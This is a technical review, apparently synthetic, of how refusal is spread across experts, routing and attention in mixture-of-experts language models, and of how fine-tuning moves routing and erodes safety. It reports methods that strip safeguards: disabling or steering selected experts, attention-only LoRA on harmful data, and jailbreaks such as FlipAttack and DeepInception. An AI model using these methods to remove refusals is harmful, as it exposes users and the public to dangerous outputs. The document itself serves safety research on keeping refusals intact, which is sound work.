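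The small study *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* disabled five experts that were more active on *harmless* prompts, which cut refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful requests. A search for experts that are unusually active on harmful requests would have missed all five. Disabling a second set, chosen by how strongly the router's weights for each expert affected the model's loss, cut refusals from 34 to 22. The two starting counts differ by ten refusals before any experts were disabled, so I wouldn't read much into the exact size of either drop.

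### Topic or refusal

If a set of harmful requests includes many about poisons and explosives, experts that process chemistry will be unusually active on it, just as they would be on a chemistry textbook. Repeated sampling won't filter these experts out, because every sample comes from the same pool of requests and has roughly the same mix of topics.

*RARE* tests this with three controls that each change the model's behaviour or the request's intent while keeping the topic roughly constant. It compares routing probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

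The first control feeds the model a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the divergence between the two continuations was 0.043, compared with 0.247 between refusals of two different requests. The corresponding divergences were 0.014 and 0.349 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 0.005 and 0.031 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The second control added a fixed prefix to harmless coding and translation requests to make the model refuse them. The prefix changed the routing of the original request by only 0.01 to 0.035, while coding and translation requests still diverged by 0.34 when both had the prefix. The third control rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, for example replacing a plan to hack a government database with a plan to protect it. These pairs diverged by 0.10, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful requests. The rewriting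 inevitably also changes some of the subject matter, so the 0.10 is not purely an effect of harmful intent.

These averages are consistent with routing that mostly follows topic while a small group of experts still responds to refusal, and *RARE* explicitly leaves that possibility open. The comparison for Qwen3-30B-A3B also records the eight most-used experts in each layer, and an average of 7.18 were the same for the refusal and the compliant answer. The remaining 0.82 per layer adds up to about 39 experts over 48 layers, more than three times the 12 that *SAFEx* found.

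Finding that group is harder because an expert rarely has a single function. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into more interpretable features, to find what predicts the use of each expert. For every expert in one late layer, it grouped the 20 most predictive features by meaning. The features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. The experts therefore have some coherence, but each still serves many unrelated purposes, any of which could explain why it is active on a harmful request. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) likewise concludes that we shouldn't expect routing to follow human categories unless developers train for it.

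Interventions can help identify the experts that support refusal if they include the right controls. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, studied topics such as religion and money, not refusal, but their controls would carry over. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they added experts associated with religion to the selected set, at about the weight a top-ranked expert normally gets. This made religious words 3.45 times as likely, while adding random experts had no such effect. In a separate test with a stronger intervention, experts matched for how often the model normally uses them, or for the size of their output, had much weaker effects than the religion experts. Yet removing one religion expert that the model had selected itself did not reliably make religious words less likely, compared with removing a matched expert. An expert can therefore promote a behavior without being necessary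 for it, so a search for refusal experts needs to test both whether adding an expert increases refusal and whether removing it reduces refusal.

A refusal expert should be active when the model refuses requests on many topics, less active when the model answers those same requests, and not especially active on harmless requests with the same vocabulary. Disabling it should also reduce refusals more than disabling an equally active expert in the same layer. None of the studies above runs all of these checks on the same experts.

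### How concentrated the routing difference is

Marbut and colleagues measured how many experts a model uses differently for harmful and harmless prompts. They ran 200 prompts of each kind through GPT-OSS-20B, OLMoE and Mixtral and recorded which expert the router ranked first for each of the last five tokens. An expert's routing difference is its frequency on harmful prompts minus its frequency on harmless ones.

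They summarised these differences with entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference and high when many share it. With no system prompt (the instructions a deployer can put before every conversation), the entropy was 1.42 for GPT-OSS, 1.66 for OLMoE and 3.17 for Mixtral. If these are natural-log entropies taken over all the experts in a model, they correspond to about 4, 5 and 24 experts sharing the difference equally. GPT-OSS and OLMoE seem to have a few distinctive experts, while Mixtral doesn't.

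Much of that concentration comes from counting only the top-ranked expert. The first of GPT-OSS's four selected experts has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so this count leaves out three experts with nearly the same weight. When Marbut and colleagues counted every selected expert, the entropy rose to 2.20 for GPT-OSS and 2.80 for OLMoE, while Mixtral's stayed at about 3.15. Interpreted as before, these values correspond to about 9 experts for GPT-OSS, 16 for OLMoE and 23 for Mixtral.

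A low entropy also doesn't show that the distinctive experts control refusal. To test whether they do, Marbut and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states as it runs. They took the average difference in an expert's output between harmful and harmless prompts, subtracted it during generation, and measured how many harmful requests the model answered. In GPT-OSS without a system prompt, steering experts with large routing differences had an average success rate of 32%, against 12% for randomly chosen experts. The figures were 27% and 28% in OLMoE, and 25% and 23% in Mixtral. With a system prompt, steering the experts with large routing differences in Mixtral was less successful than steering random ones. Routing differences helped to identify which experts to steer only in GPT-OSS.

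Marbut and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that their measure finds experts that detect harm but misses those that produce the refusal. They recorded routing only on the prompt, before the model began its reply.

### The part that attention plays

The same experiments provide indirect evidence that some of the refusal signal bypasses the experts. Each layer adds its experts' outputs to a hidden state that already contains the results of attention and of earlier layers. Steering with the layer's full output made the models answer 66% to 94% of harmful requests. Marbut and colleagues then tested how much of that success the experts' outputs could reproduce.

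When the search could pick any layer, a single expert recovered 78% of the full effect on average. When the search had to use the same layer and token position as the full-output method, a single expert recovered 54%, and all the experts in that layer together recovered 61%. The remaining 39% is signal that reached the output without passing through that layer's experts.

The percentages overstate the experts' role because they don't account for how often the models answered without steering. Mixtral with no system prompt already answered 46% of the harmful requests. Steering one expert at the fixed location left it at about 45%, which counts as a recovery of 49%. Subtracting the unsteered rate from both figures lowers the fixed-location average for single experts from 54% to about 45%, and lowers Mixtral's to zero or slightly below under every system prompt. This correction strengthens the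 case that refusal isn't confined to the experts.

The effect of system prompts suggests that attention in particular supports refusal. Marbut and colleagues tested a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and a longer set of safety guidelines. At the fixed location, single-expert recovery in GPT-OSS fell from 69% with no system prompt to 53% with the short one and 16% with the long one. In Mixtral it fell from 49% to 9% and then 1%. A model takes in its system prompt through attention, so refusals that depend on those instructions may rely more on attention. OLMoE didn't follow the pattern, and its recovery stayed at 95% or more. But it is poorly aligned to begin with, and answered 64% of the requests with no steering or system prompt.

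This is an inference, and Marbut and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test would have to isolate attention's contribution. The hidden state that bypasses one layer's experts also contains the output of experts in earlier layers, so some of the missing signal may come from those earlier experts rather than from attention. Marbut and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS without its usual step-by-step reasoning, and its refusals may work differently when it reasons first.

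Studies of attention itself make the inference more plausible. Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan and colleagues identified heads that focus on an empty reasoning section when the model processes a harmful request, and confirmed by intervening on them that they support refusal. The most influential heads were in the lower layers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models reduce refusal. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) studied a 320-billion-parameter MoE model and found that attention, the dense and shared layers, and the routed experts each account for little of its refusal alone, and that most of the effect comes from these parts acting together.

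Fine-tuning that leaves the listed experts untouched could therefore still weaken refusals by changing attention.

### Why the answer differs between models

The three models in Marbut and colleagues' study differ widely in how they divide up their parameters.

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Parameters per expert (millions) | Entropy, top-ranked expert | Entropy, all selected experts |
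|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 24.9 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 176 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Mixtral has the fewest experts and the highest entropy. Marbut and colleagues suggest that with only eight large experts in a layer, each has to do many different things. That fits the earlier finding that most of Mixtral's experts serve both harmful and harmless prompts. But the comparison covers only three models, each from a different developer, and they differ in safety training as well as architecture.

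Expert size also explains why *SAFEx* needed to disable only two experts in Mixtral to remove about 20 points of refusal, even though Mixtral has the most diffuse routing. Those two experts contain around 350 million parameters, roughly six times as many as the twelve in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With eight experts per layer and $k = 2$, an average Mixtral expert also processes a quarter of all tokens, compared with a sixteenth in Qwen3. Disabling a Mixtral expert is therefore a much blunter intervention than disabling a Qwen3 expert, and counting the experts on a list reveals little about how localised refusal is unless one also considers their size.

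The number of experts selected per token, $k$, affects how much a count of top-ranked experts leaves out. It may also affect whether a concept has experts of its own. Athmaram and colleagues compared the sequences of experts, one per layer, that models use most for six concepts. All six concepts had distinct sequences in Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE ($k = 8$), five did in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ($k = 6$), and three did in Qwen1.5-MoE ($k = 4$). If refusal behaves like these concepts, its experts may be harder to separate from others in models with a small $k$.

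Shared experts are always active, on harmful and harmless prompts alike, so comparing activation rates can't show whether they matter to refusal. Finding out what a shared expert contributes requires probing the expert itself or intervening on it. Marbut and colleagues studied only models without shared experts, so their results don't address this question. Athmaram and colleagues think shared experts may be one reason they couldn't steer DeepSeek-V2-Lite towards religion by promoting routed experts. But the same method worked fairly well on Qwen1.5-MoE, which also has a shared expert, and had only a slight effect on OLMoE, which has none.

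### What a list of experts is good for

These methods can identify candidate refusal experts in a particular model. The list doesn't apply to other models, even those with a similar architecture, and it may not apply under another system prompt. Marbut and colleagues tried three system prompts on GPT-OSS and Mixtral, and in both models the best single expert for steering was different under each prompt. It makes sense to build the list with the system prompt the finished product will use.

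Tests that disable the listed experts should check the answers as well as the refusal rate, because an intervention can lower the refusal rate by damaging the model in general. When Marbut and colleagues steered GPT-OSS with one expert at the fixed location, it refused only 3% of harmful requests, which looks like a near-total loss of safety. But it gave a substantive answer to only 38%, and the other 59% of its responses were incoherent, evasive or off-topic.

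The list also needs rechecking after every training run, including runs on harmless data. Repeating the activation counts with the same prompts would reveal a change in routing. But an expert's weights can change while its activation count stays the same, so the ablation and its matched controls need repeating too.

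## Telling a moved router from changed experts

When a fine-tuned MoE model refuses fewer harmful requests, the cause may be rerouting or some other change in the model. Researchers can easily measure a shift in routing, and in three models it grew almost in step with the drop in refusals. That correlation is weak evidence of a cause, since most things about a model change together during training. A better test is to force the fine-tuned model to use its routing from before fine-tuning. The results so far suggest that rerouting causes part of the damage, but nobody seems to have published how large that part is.

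### Safety routing drift

For a harmful request, Kim and colleagues define safety routing drift as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned model's router probabilities, $p$, and the fine-tuned model's, $q$:

$$d = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum covers every expert in a layer, including those the router doesn't select. Drift is zero if both models give every expert the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Because $p_i$ multiplies each term, the same proportional change counts for more in an expert that had a higher probability in the aligned model. Each MoE layer has its own drift, so a single figure for the whole model is an average over layers and requests.

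Some papers, such as *RARE*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. For small changes, it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so figures from the two measures aren't directly comparable.

### A small drift can replace an expert

Drift measures how much the probabilities change, but an expert runs only if it ranks among the top $k$, so the amount of drift doesn't reliably indicate whether the selected experts have changed. The four-expert layer has logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1 and selects two experts per token, and expert 2 helps the model refuse. The table compares two changes that fine-tuning might make.

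| | Router probabilities | Experts that run | Weight of expert 2 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.45, 0.28, 0.20, 0.07 | 1 and 2 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Expert 2's logit falls by 0.4 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.22, 0.07 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Expert 1's logit rises by 1.5 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.08, 0.03 | 1 and 2 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The first change removes expert 2 from the computation. The second leaves it running but produces about 18 times as much drift, so someone who looked only at drift would worry about the second change when the first is the greater concern.

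The reason is that the two quantities depend on different things. When one expert's logit moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the drift is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ is that expert's probability. Whether the selection changes depends on the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out. If expert 3's logit had been 1.49, lowering expert 2's by 0.02 would have swapped them, with a drift of about 0.00004.

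Averaging drift across layers makes such swaps even harder to detect. In a 16-layer model, a drift of 0.015 in one layer and none in the others gives an average below 0.001.

The obvious remedy is to record top-$k$ overlap as well. If $T_{\text{align}}$ and $T_{\text{ft}}$ are the sets of experts that the two models select for the same token, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_{\text{align}} \cap T_{\text{ft}}|}{k}$$

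In the example, the overlap is 0.5 after the first change and 1 after the second. But overlap measures only which experts run, not how much weight each one gets. After the second change, expert 2 still runs, but its weight has fallen from 0.28 to 0.11. In a model that rescales the weights to sum to one, it falls from 0.38 to 0.12. If the refusal depends on how strongly expert 2 contributes, this drop could weaken the refusal without changing the overlap.

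Logging both measures at each layer therefore makes sense. Anyone with a list of candidate refusal experts can also log the total weight those experts receive, which falls in both cases. The log should record which experts actually ran, because scores alone can miss changes in some routers. In Moonlight, for example, a calculation based only on the sigmoid scores would miss a change in the learned bias.

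### Drift and harmfulness in three models

Kim and colleagues tracked drift in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite as they fine-tuned each model in a benign run and a harmful run, each about 500 steps long. The benign run used 5,500 examples from Alpaca. The harmful run used 5,000 examples from SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, plus 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails.

At intervals during training, they gave the model harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten categories such as fraud and malware. They measured drift at the last token of each request, by which point the model has processed all of it. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, scored the responses for harmfulness. The table gives the correlation between drift and harmfulness over each run.

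| Model | Benign run | Harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With the mix of SAMSum and harmful examples, the harmfulness score rose from 0 to 62% for OLMoE, from 3% to 49% for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 0 to 70% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the drift stayed below 0.003 in all six runs. Since Kim and colleagues did not report top-$k$ overlap, it's unclear how many experts this drift replaced. As the four-expert layer shows, it could have replaced none, or a few in the layers that matter.

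Drift values are also hard to compare between models. The plotted drift reaches about 0.0012 for OLMoE and 0.0028 for Qwen1.5-MoE, yet OLMoE had the higher harmfulness score at the end of the harmful run. A warning threshold chosen for one model probably won't suit another.

In OLMoE, the drift was much larger in the upper (later) layers. Kim and colleagues think this is because language models usually distinguish harmful content only after their middle layers. A simpler possible explanation is that small changes accumulate as each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so later routers receive inputs that have changed more. Measuring drift on harmless requests could separate the two explanations. If that drift is just as concentrated in the upper layers, the pattern has little to do with harm.

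### Neither the router nor the experts had changed

Kim and colleagues normally fine-tune with LoRA, and for all three models they attach its small matrices only to attention. The router's matrices and the experts' weights therefore stay exactly as they were in the aligned model, which is the most informative detail for finding the cause. In OLMoE, this setup trains about one million parameters, or 0.015% of the model.

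Any drift in such a run must come from the hidden states, which the retrained attention layers have altered. The experts also receive these altered hidden states.

This rules out changed expert weights as the cause of the 62% score. The remaining possible causes are the new routing and the changed attention, which could weaken a refusal directly or by giving the experts different inputs. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights on the same data, and the harmfulness score reached 58%, so training the experts as well did no additional damage in this case.

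A model can lose most of its refusals even when fine-tuning changes neither the router's weights nor the experts' weights, so a moved router and changed experts are not the only possible explanations.

### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, whatever causes them to rise. For example, the numbers from 0 to 10 and their square roots have a correlation of 0.96. If these were measurements at 11 checkpoints, the usual significance test would give a p-value of about 3 in a million. This greatly overstates the evidence, because the test assumes the checkpoints are independent, and successive checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model.

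The p-values that Kim and colleagues report, from one in ten thousand down to one in ten billion, are of this kind. Most of them match a test on about 11 checkpoints, which many other quantities would also have passed. For example, OLMoE's score for summarising dialogues rose from 31.8 to 49.3 in the harmful run and would probably correlate well with harmfulness too, but nobody would conclude that better summaries make a model unsafe.

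Comparing the runs gives somewhat more convincing evidence. Over the same number of steps, the harmful data produced more drift and more harmful answers than the benign data, so training length can't explain the difference. But the harmful examples could cause the two effects separately, producing drift by moving the hidden states and harmful answers by teaching the model to comply.

Better observational evidence could come from checking whether harmfulness rises most between the same checkpoints as drift does, which removes their shared upward trend. One could also repeat the run with many random seeds and check whether the copies that had drifted furthest by a given step had lost the most refusals. Even a clear correlation would not rule out a common cause, because a larger change in attention could move the routing and separately weaken refusals.

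Zhang and colleagues found that routing mostly follows topic and that safety behaviour can change with little change in routing, which is evidence for changed experts rather than a moved router.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the drift in the correlation study was also small. Both are compatible with routing that barely changes while refusals disappear. The disagreement is about whether such a small change matters. Restoring the original routing might settle that, but measuring the change more precisely won't.

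### Putting the original routing back

Liang and colleagues did this for models that fine-tuning had made safer. They suspected that ordinary safety training can improve test results by routing jailbreak prompts away from the experts that comply with them, without correcting those experts. If so, forcing the prompts through their original experts should restore the unsafe answers.

The researchers first fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three kinds of jailbreak: FlipAttack, which disguises a request by altering its characters; DeepInception, which wraps it in nested stories; and persuasive rewriting. They then ran the jailbreak prompts through the original model and recorded the routing in every layer. Finally, they ran the same prompts through the fine-tuned model, using the recorded routing to process the prompts and the model's own router to generate the replies.

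The scores are the share of responses that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, considered harmless. The last column divides the drop by the original gain.

| Jailbreak | Original model | After full fine-tuning | With original routing restored | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 73% |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 51% |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 59% |

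Between half and three quarters of the improvement depended on the new routing. The same test on Mixtral 8x7B lowered harmlessness by about 0.4, so the effect isn't specific to OLMoE.

The rest of the safety gain remained, and Liang and colleagues take this to mean that full fine-tuning also partly repaired the experts. That is plausible, but full fine-tuning changes attention too, which may explain some of the remaining gain. Routing may also explain some of it, because the test did not change the routing of the reply. The drops in the table could therefore understate routing's contribution.

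Forcing a model to use a recorded routing could also break its refusals simply by disrupting the model. Liang and colleagues provide a partial check. They ran the test on models trained with RASA, their method for retraining jailbreak-activated experts, and harmlessness fell by only 0.04 to 0.06. But RASA had barely changed the routing (its KL divergence from the original was 0.004 to 0.006, against 0.022 to 0.054 after full fine-tuning), so restoring the original routing changed much less. A stricter control would give the fully fine-tuned model a routing change of the same size in an unrelated direction.

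The size of the shift was also a poor guide to its importance. Full fine-tuning moved the routing by 0.054 for DeepInception and 0.022 for the persuasive prompts, yet undoing the shift made the result worse by almost the same amount in both cases, 0.46 and 0.45. The fine-tuned model still used the jailbreak-activated experts fairly often, only 15–18% less than before. A modest change in routing can apparently produce a large change in behaviour, which is a reason not to dismiss the drift Kim and colleagues reported just because it is small.

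These results concern how models gain safety, though, and they may lose it differently. Safety training rewards refusals directly, so if rerouting is the easiest way to produce them, the model will learn to reroute. Benign fine-tuning doesn't reward any particular response to harmful requests, so any change in how those requests are routed is a side effect, and there is less reason to expect it to involve the experts that matter for safety.

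### The same test on a model that has lost refusals

The test works just as well in reverse. Researchers can restore the aligned model's routing in a model that stopped refusing after fine-tuning, then count refusals again.

Kim, Song and colleagues assigned the original routing weights to a model during harmful fine-tuning, according to the slides for *SafeMoE*, their 2026 ICLR presentation. The model became less harmful than it was with its own routing. The slides show this only as a curve over 500 training steps, without numerical values, and they don't name the model.

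This test is better evidence than the correlations because it measures the effect of changing the routing. It indicates that at least part of the loss in that run depended on routing. It is unknown how large that part was, or whether the same holds after benign fine-tuning, which the test did not cover. The published paper, *SafeMoE*, claims that MoE models depend heavily on sending harmful inputs to refusal experts. The curve is consistent with this claim but can't establish that the dependence is heavy.

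Anyone with the weights of both models can repeat the test:

1. Run the aligned model on a set of harmful requests. For every prompt token and every MoE layer, save the selected experts and their weights.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same requests. In each layer, ignore the router's choice and use the saved experts and weights.
3. Let the model write its reply, and have a judge sort the replies into refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text.
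4. Compare the counts with those for the aligned model and for the fine-tuned model with its own routing.

No saved routing exists for the reply, because the aligned model would have written different words. Liang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model route its own reply, which is simple but restores the aligned model's routing only for the prompt. The alternative is to run the aligned model alongside on the same text and copy its routing for each new token. This requires memory for both models, but it also tests whether refusal depends on routing in the first words of the reply.

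The test is also worth running twice, once with the saved weights and once with only the saved selection, so that the fine-tuned router sets the weights in the second run. If expert 2 is still selected but its weight has fallen from 0.28 to 0.11, restoring the selection alone won't help.

| Result with the original routing | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Refusals return almost to the aligned model's level | The experts can still support refusal when harmful requests reach them |
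| Refusals stay low | The damage lies in attention, in the experts or in what the experts receive, and correcting the routing won't repair it |
| Refusals return partway | Routing and other changes both contribute |
| Harmful answers fall, but many replies are incoherent | The old routing doesn't suit the changed model, and the test can't identify the cause |

Incoherent replies would look like an improvement on a harmfulness score alone, so it is useful to also run harmless requests with the restored routing. If the model still answers those well, the restored routing probably isn't breaking it.

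### What the test can get wrong

If forcing the saved routing on the fine-tuned model restores refusals, that doesn't prove that rerouting caused their loss. The saved routing comes from a model that identified the request as harmful, and it may contain some of that information. It could therefore trigger a refusal whatever caused the loss. Similarly, starting the answer with a refusal phrase restored most refusals in Guo and colleagues' dense Llama model, which has no router, even though the missing phrase was only a symptom.

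The reverse experiment is to leave the aligned model's weights unchanged and force it to use the fine-tuned model's routing. If it stops refusing, rerouting alone is enough to cause the safety loss.

The two experiments can give quite different results. Suppose the aligned model answers 2% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 60%, a difference of 58 points. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned model answers 20% with the old routing, so routing accounts for 40 of those points. In the second, the aligned model answers 10% with the new routing, so routing accounts for only 8. This would mean that the new routing increases harmful answers mainly in combination with other changes, perhaps because the experts that now receive harmful requests have also become more compliant. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report the second experiment.

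A failure to recover refusal by restoring the original routing is ambiguous too. It doesn't prove that the experts changed, since attention-only LoRA leaves their weights untouched, and an expert with its original weights may still do nothing for refusal if the hidden state that reaches it no longer contains the signal it used to respond to. The failure may also come from changes to shared experts, which restoring the routing doesn't undo.

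### Separating the router, attention and experts

If routing matters, you can find out what changed it by restoring the aligned model's router matrices, rather than its recorded routing decisions, and measuring drift again. If the drift disappears, training changed the router itself. If most of it remains, the router is receiving different hidden states, and the cause lies in attention or in the experts of earlier layers.

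One can also return only the experts, or only the attention layers, to their original weights and count refusals each time. After LoRA training, this only requires leaving out the small matrices attached to that part of the model. Liang and colleagues used such swaps to check which experts mattered in their safety-trained OLMoE, and compared them with swaps of randomly chosen experts. That comparison is necessary because undoing any large part of the training may bring back some refusals.

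During these swaps, the routing should stay fixed at the fine-tuned model's choices. Otherwise, restoring an early layer's experts changes the hidden states that later routers receive, and a recovery in safety could come from changed routing.

In Kim and colleagues' attention-only runs, training never changed the router matrices, so restoring the originals would have no effect. Freezing the router would not have prevented the drift either.

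## Choosing which weights to train and whether to freeze the router

When fine-tuning an MoE model, one can train all the weights, freeze the router and train the rest, train a few selected experts, train only attention, or train only the router. Every option except the first leaves some of the aligned model's weights unchanged, but nobody seems to have shown that any of them reliably preserves refusals. Freezing the router is a common precaution and barely reduces task performance. Routing can still change, however, because the router's choices also depend on the hidden states it receives.

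### Why a frozen router still changes its choices

The router computes its logits as $r = W_r h$. Fine-tuning can change the matrix by $\Delta W_r$ and the hidden state by $\Delta h$. If $h' = h + \Delta h$ is the new hidden state, the logits change by

$$r' - r = W_r\,\Delta h + \Delta W_r\,h'$$

Freezing the router prevents routing changes caused by updates to the router's own weights. Routing can still change if training alters the router's input by modifying anything that comes before it, such as the attention in the same layer or any part of an earlier layer.

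Suppose the hidden state in the four-expert layer has just two components. The router's rows could then be these:

| Expert | Router row | Logit for h = (1, 1) | Logit for h = (0.6, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In the aligned model, the token arrives as (1, 1), and the router selects experts 1 and 2. Fine-tuning then changes an earlier layer, so the same token arrives as (0.6, 1.3). The router's matrix hasn't changed, but the router now selects experts 1 and 3, so expert 2, which helped the model refuse, no longer runs.

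With these rows, expert 3 ranks above expert 2 whenever the second component is more than twice the first. The example uses a large shift, about a third of the length of $h$, to keep the numbers simple.

Training leaves a router's choices for a given text unchanged only if every trained weight comes after that router. For example, training only the experts in the last MoE layer would not change how any given text is routed. The model's reply could still contain different words, which would have their own routing.

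### Training everything, or everything except the router

Full fine-tuning trains every weight, and it tends to change a router row and its expert together. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) explain in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that, for a given token, the router's row for a selected expert and the expert's own weights receive gradients along the same input direction. Data that changes what an expert does can therefore also change which tokens the router sends to it.

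Freezing the router breaks this link, but researchers disagree about the drawbacks. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) argues that freezing the router severely limits how well the experts can adapt, and recommends penalizing changes in the router's logits instead. The paper studies how models forget old tasks as they learn new ones, not safety.

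Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, found almost no downside. Their benchmark, MoE-Bench, compares ways of training MoE models on performance, efficiency and safety. For the fine-tuning part, they trained OLMoE and the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-MoE on LIMA, a small, hand-picked set of instructions and answers. They split each run in half and froze the experts, the router or nothing in each half, which gives nine schedules.

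The preferred schedule was full training followed by training with a frozen router. The table compares it with three other schedules for OLMoE. Accuracy is the average over five tests of reasoning and knowledge. The other columns give Llama Guard scores on three sets of prompts. These scores appear to be the percentage of responses that the classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Schedule for OLMoE | Accuracy | Malicious | CoNa | Controversial |
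|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training throughout | 65.16 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Full training, then frozen router | 65.35 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 60.0 |
| Frozen router throughout | 65.15 | 57.0 | 69.7 | 65.0 |
| Full training, then frozen experts | 64.73 | 60.0 | 74.0 | 67.5 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that freezing the router halfway through training gave the best reasoning and the least harmful output, but the differences are very small. On Llama Guard's scores, this schedule beat full training on one set of prompts, tied on another and did worse on the third. Scores for the Controversial set move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 prompts, so the gain there would be three responses. The schedule did better more consistently on OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores how likely a text is to break its content rules. Its average score was lower on all three sets (0.24 against 0.27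 on the Malicious prompts, for example). The schedule's output was also less harmful according to a reward model trained to predict human preferences.

The efficiency results are similar. Removing the least-used expert from each layer lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in the recommended OLMoE and 4.8 points in the fully trained one. The recommended model also spread tokens slightly more evenly across experts. But Qiu and colleagues say in an appendix that no fine-tuning schedule meaningfully changed these measures.

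All three safety tools measure how harmful the text is and don't count refusals, so a confused or irrelevant answer can score as well as a refusal. The results also don't include the models' scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much safety any schedule preserved. If the original OLMoE model had no safety training, it refused few requests even before fine-tuning.

Some of the numbers must also be mistakes. In the OLMoE safety results, the row for a router frozen throughout is identical to a row for a reduced router learning rate, and two other rows are duplicated in the same way. The reward model's scores for CoNa and Controversial match exactly under every schedule. The DeepSeek-MoE results can't show which schedule is safest, because Llama Guard flagged at most 3% of that model's responses under any of them.

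MoE-Bench is decent evidence that freezing the router has little effect on accuracy. For example, DeepSeek-MoE scored 64.90 with the router frozen throughout and 64.97 without. MoE-Bench is very weak evidence, however, that freezing the router protects refusals.

### Training only attention

Training only the attention layers can be enough for a model to learn a task. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to summarise dialogues, attention-only LoRA scored 1.1 points lower than full fine-tuning.

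Training only the attention weights didn't protect OLMoE's refusals, as the drift experiments showed, and larger models are vulnerable too. Kim and colleagues also trained attention-only LoRA on 500 purely harmful examples in five larger models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x22B. The trained matrices made up less than 0.02% of each model's parameters, yet harmfulness scores rose from between 1% and 7% to between 67% and 84%. These were deliberate attacks, and harmless data would presumably do much less damage.

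### Training only the experts a task uses

In 2024, when most cheap fine-tuning methods assumed a dense model, researchers at DeepSeek proposed one that makes use of the experts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, call it expert-specialised fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of the task data. Wang and colleagues found that 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens were enough.
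2. Run the sample through the model and score every routed expert in each layer. The score is either the expert's share of all selections in that layer or its average weight from the router.
3. In each layer, add experts to a list from the highest score down until their scores sum to a threshold, 0.2 for selection shares or 0.1 for weights.
4. Train only the listed experts. Freeze the other experts, the shared experts, attention and the router.

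With a threshold of 0.2, the trained experts account for about a fifth of the selections on the task, and frozen experts account for the rest. On average, between 2 and 15 of the 66 experts in each layer were trained in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only model in the study. Wang and colleagues tested the model on maths, code and four narrower tasks, including Cherokee translation and predicting legal judgments, and measured how well it kept its general abilities.

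| Method | Average score on the tasks | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LoRA on nearly all weights | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| Selected experts, by selection share | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Selected experts, by router weight | 50.2 | 60.6 |

The method learned the tasks nearly as well as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Training an equal number of random experts instead of the selected ones lowered the average task score by 3 to 4 points. When Wang and colleagues also trained the shared experts, the general ability score fell from 61.5 to 60.7, and it fell to 60.3 when they added attention, the router and the embeddings.

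The seven tests of general ability cover things like trivia, common sense and following instructions, but none of them measures refusals, so they don't show whether the models that forgot less also stayed safer. Half of the training data in these runs was general alignment data, which may have helped every method. No later safety test of expert-specialised fine-tuning seems to exist.

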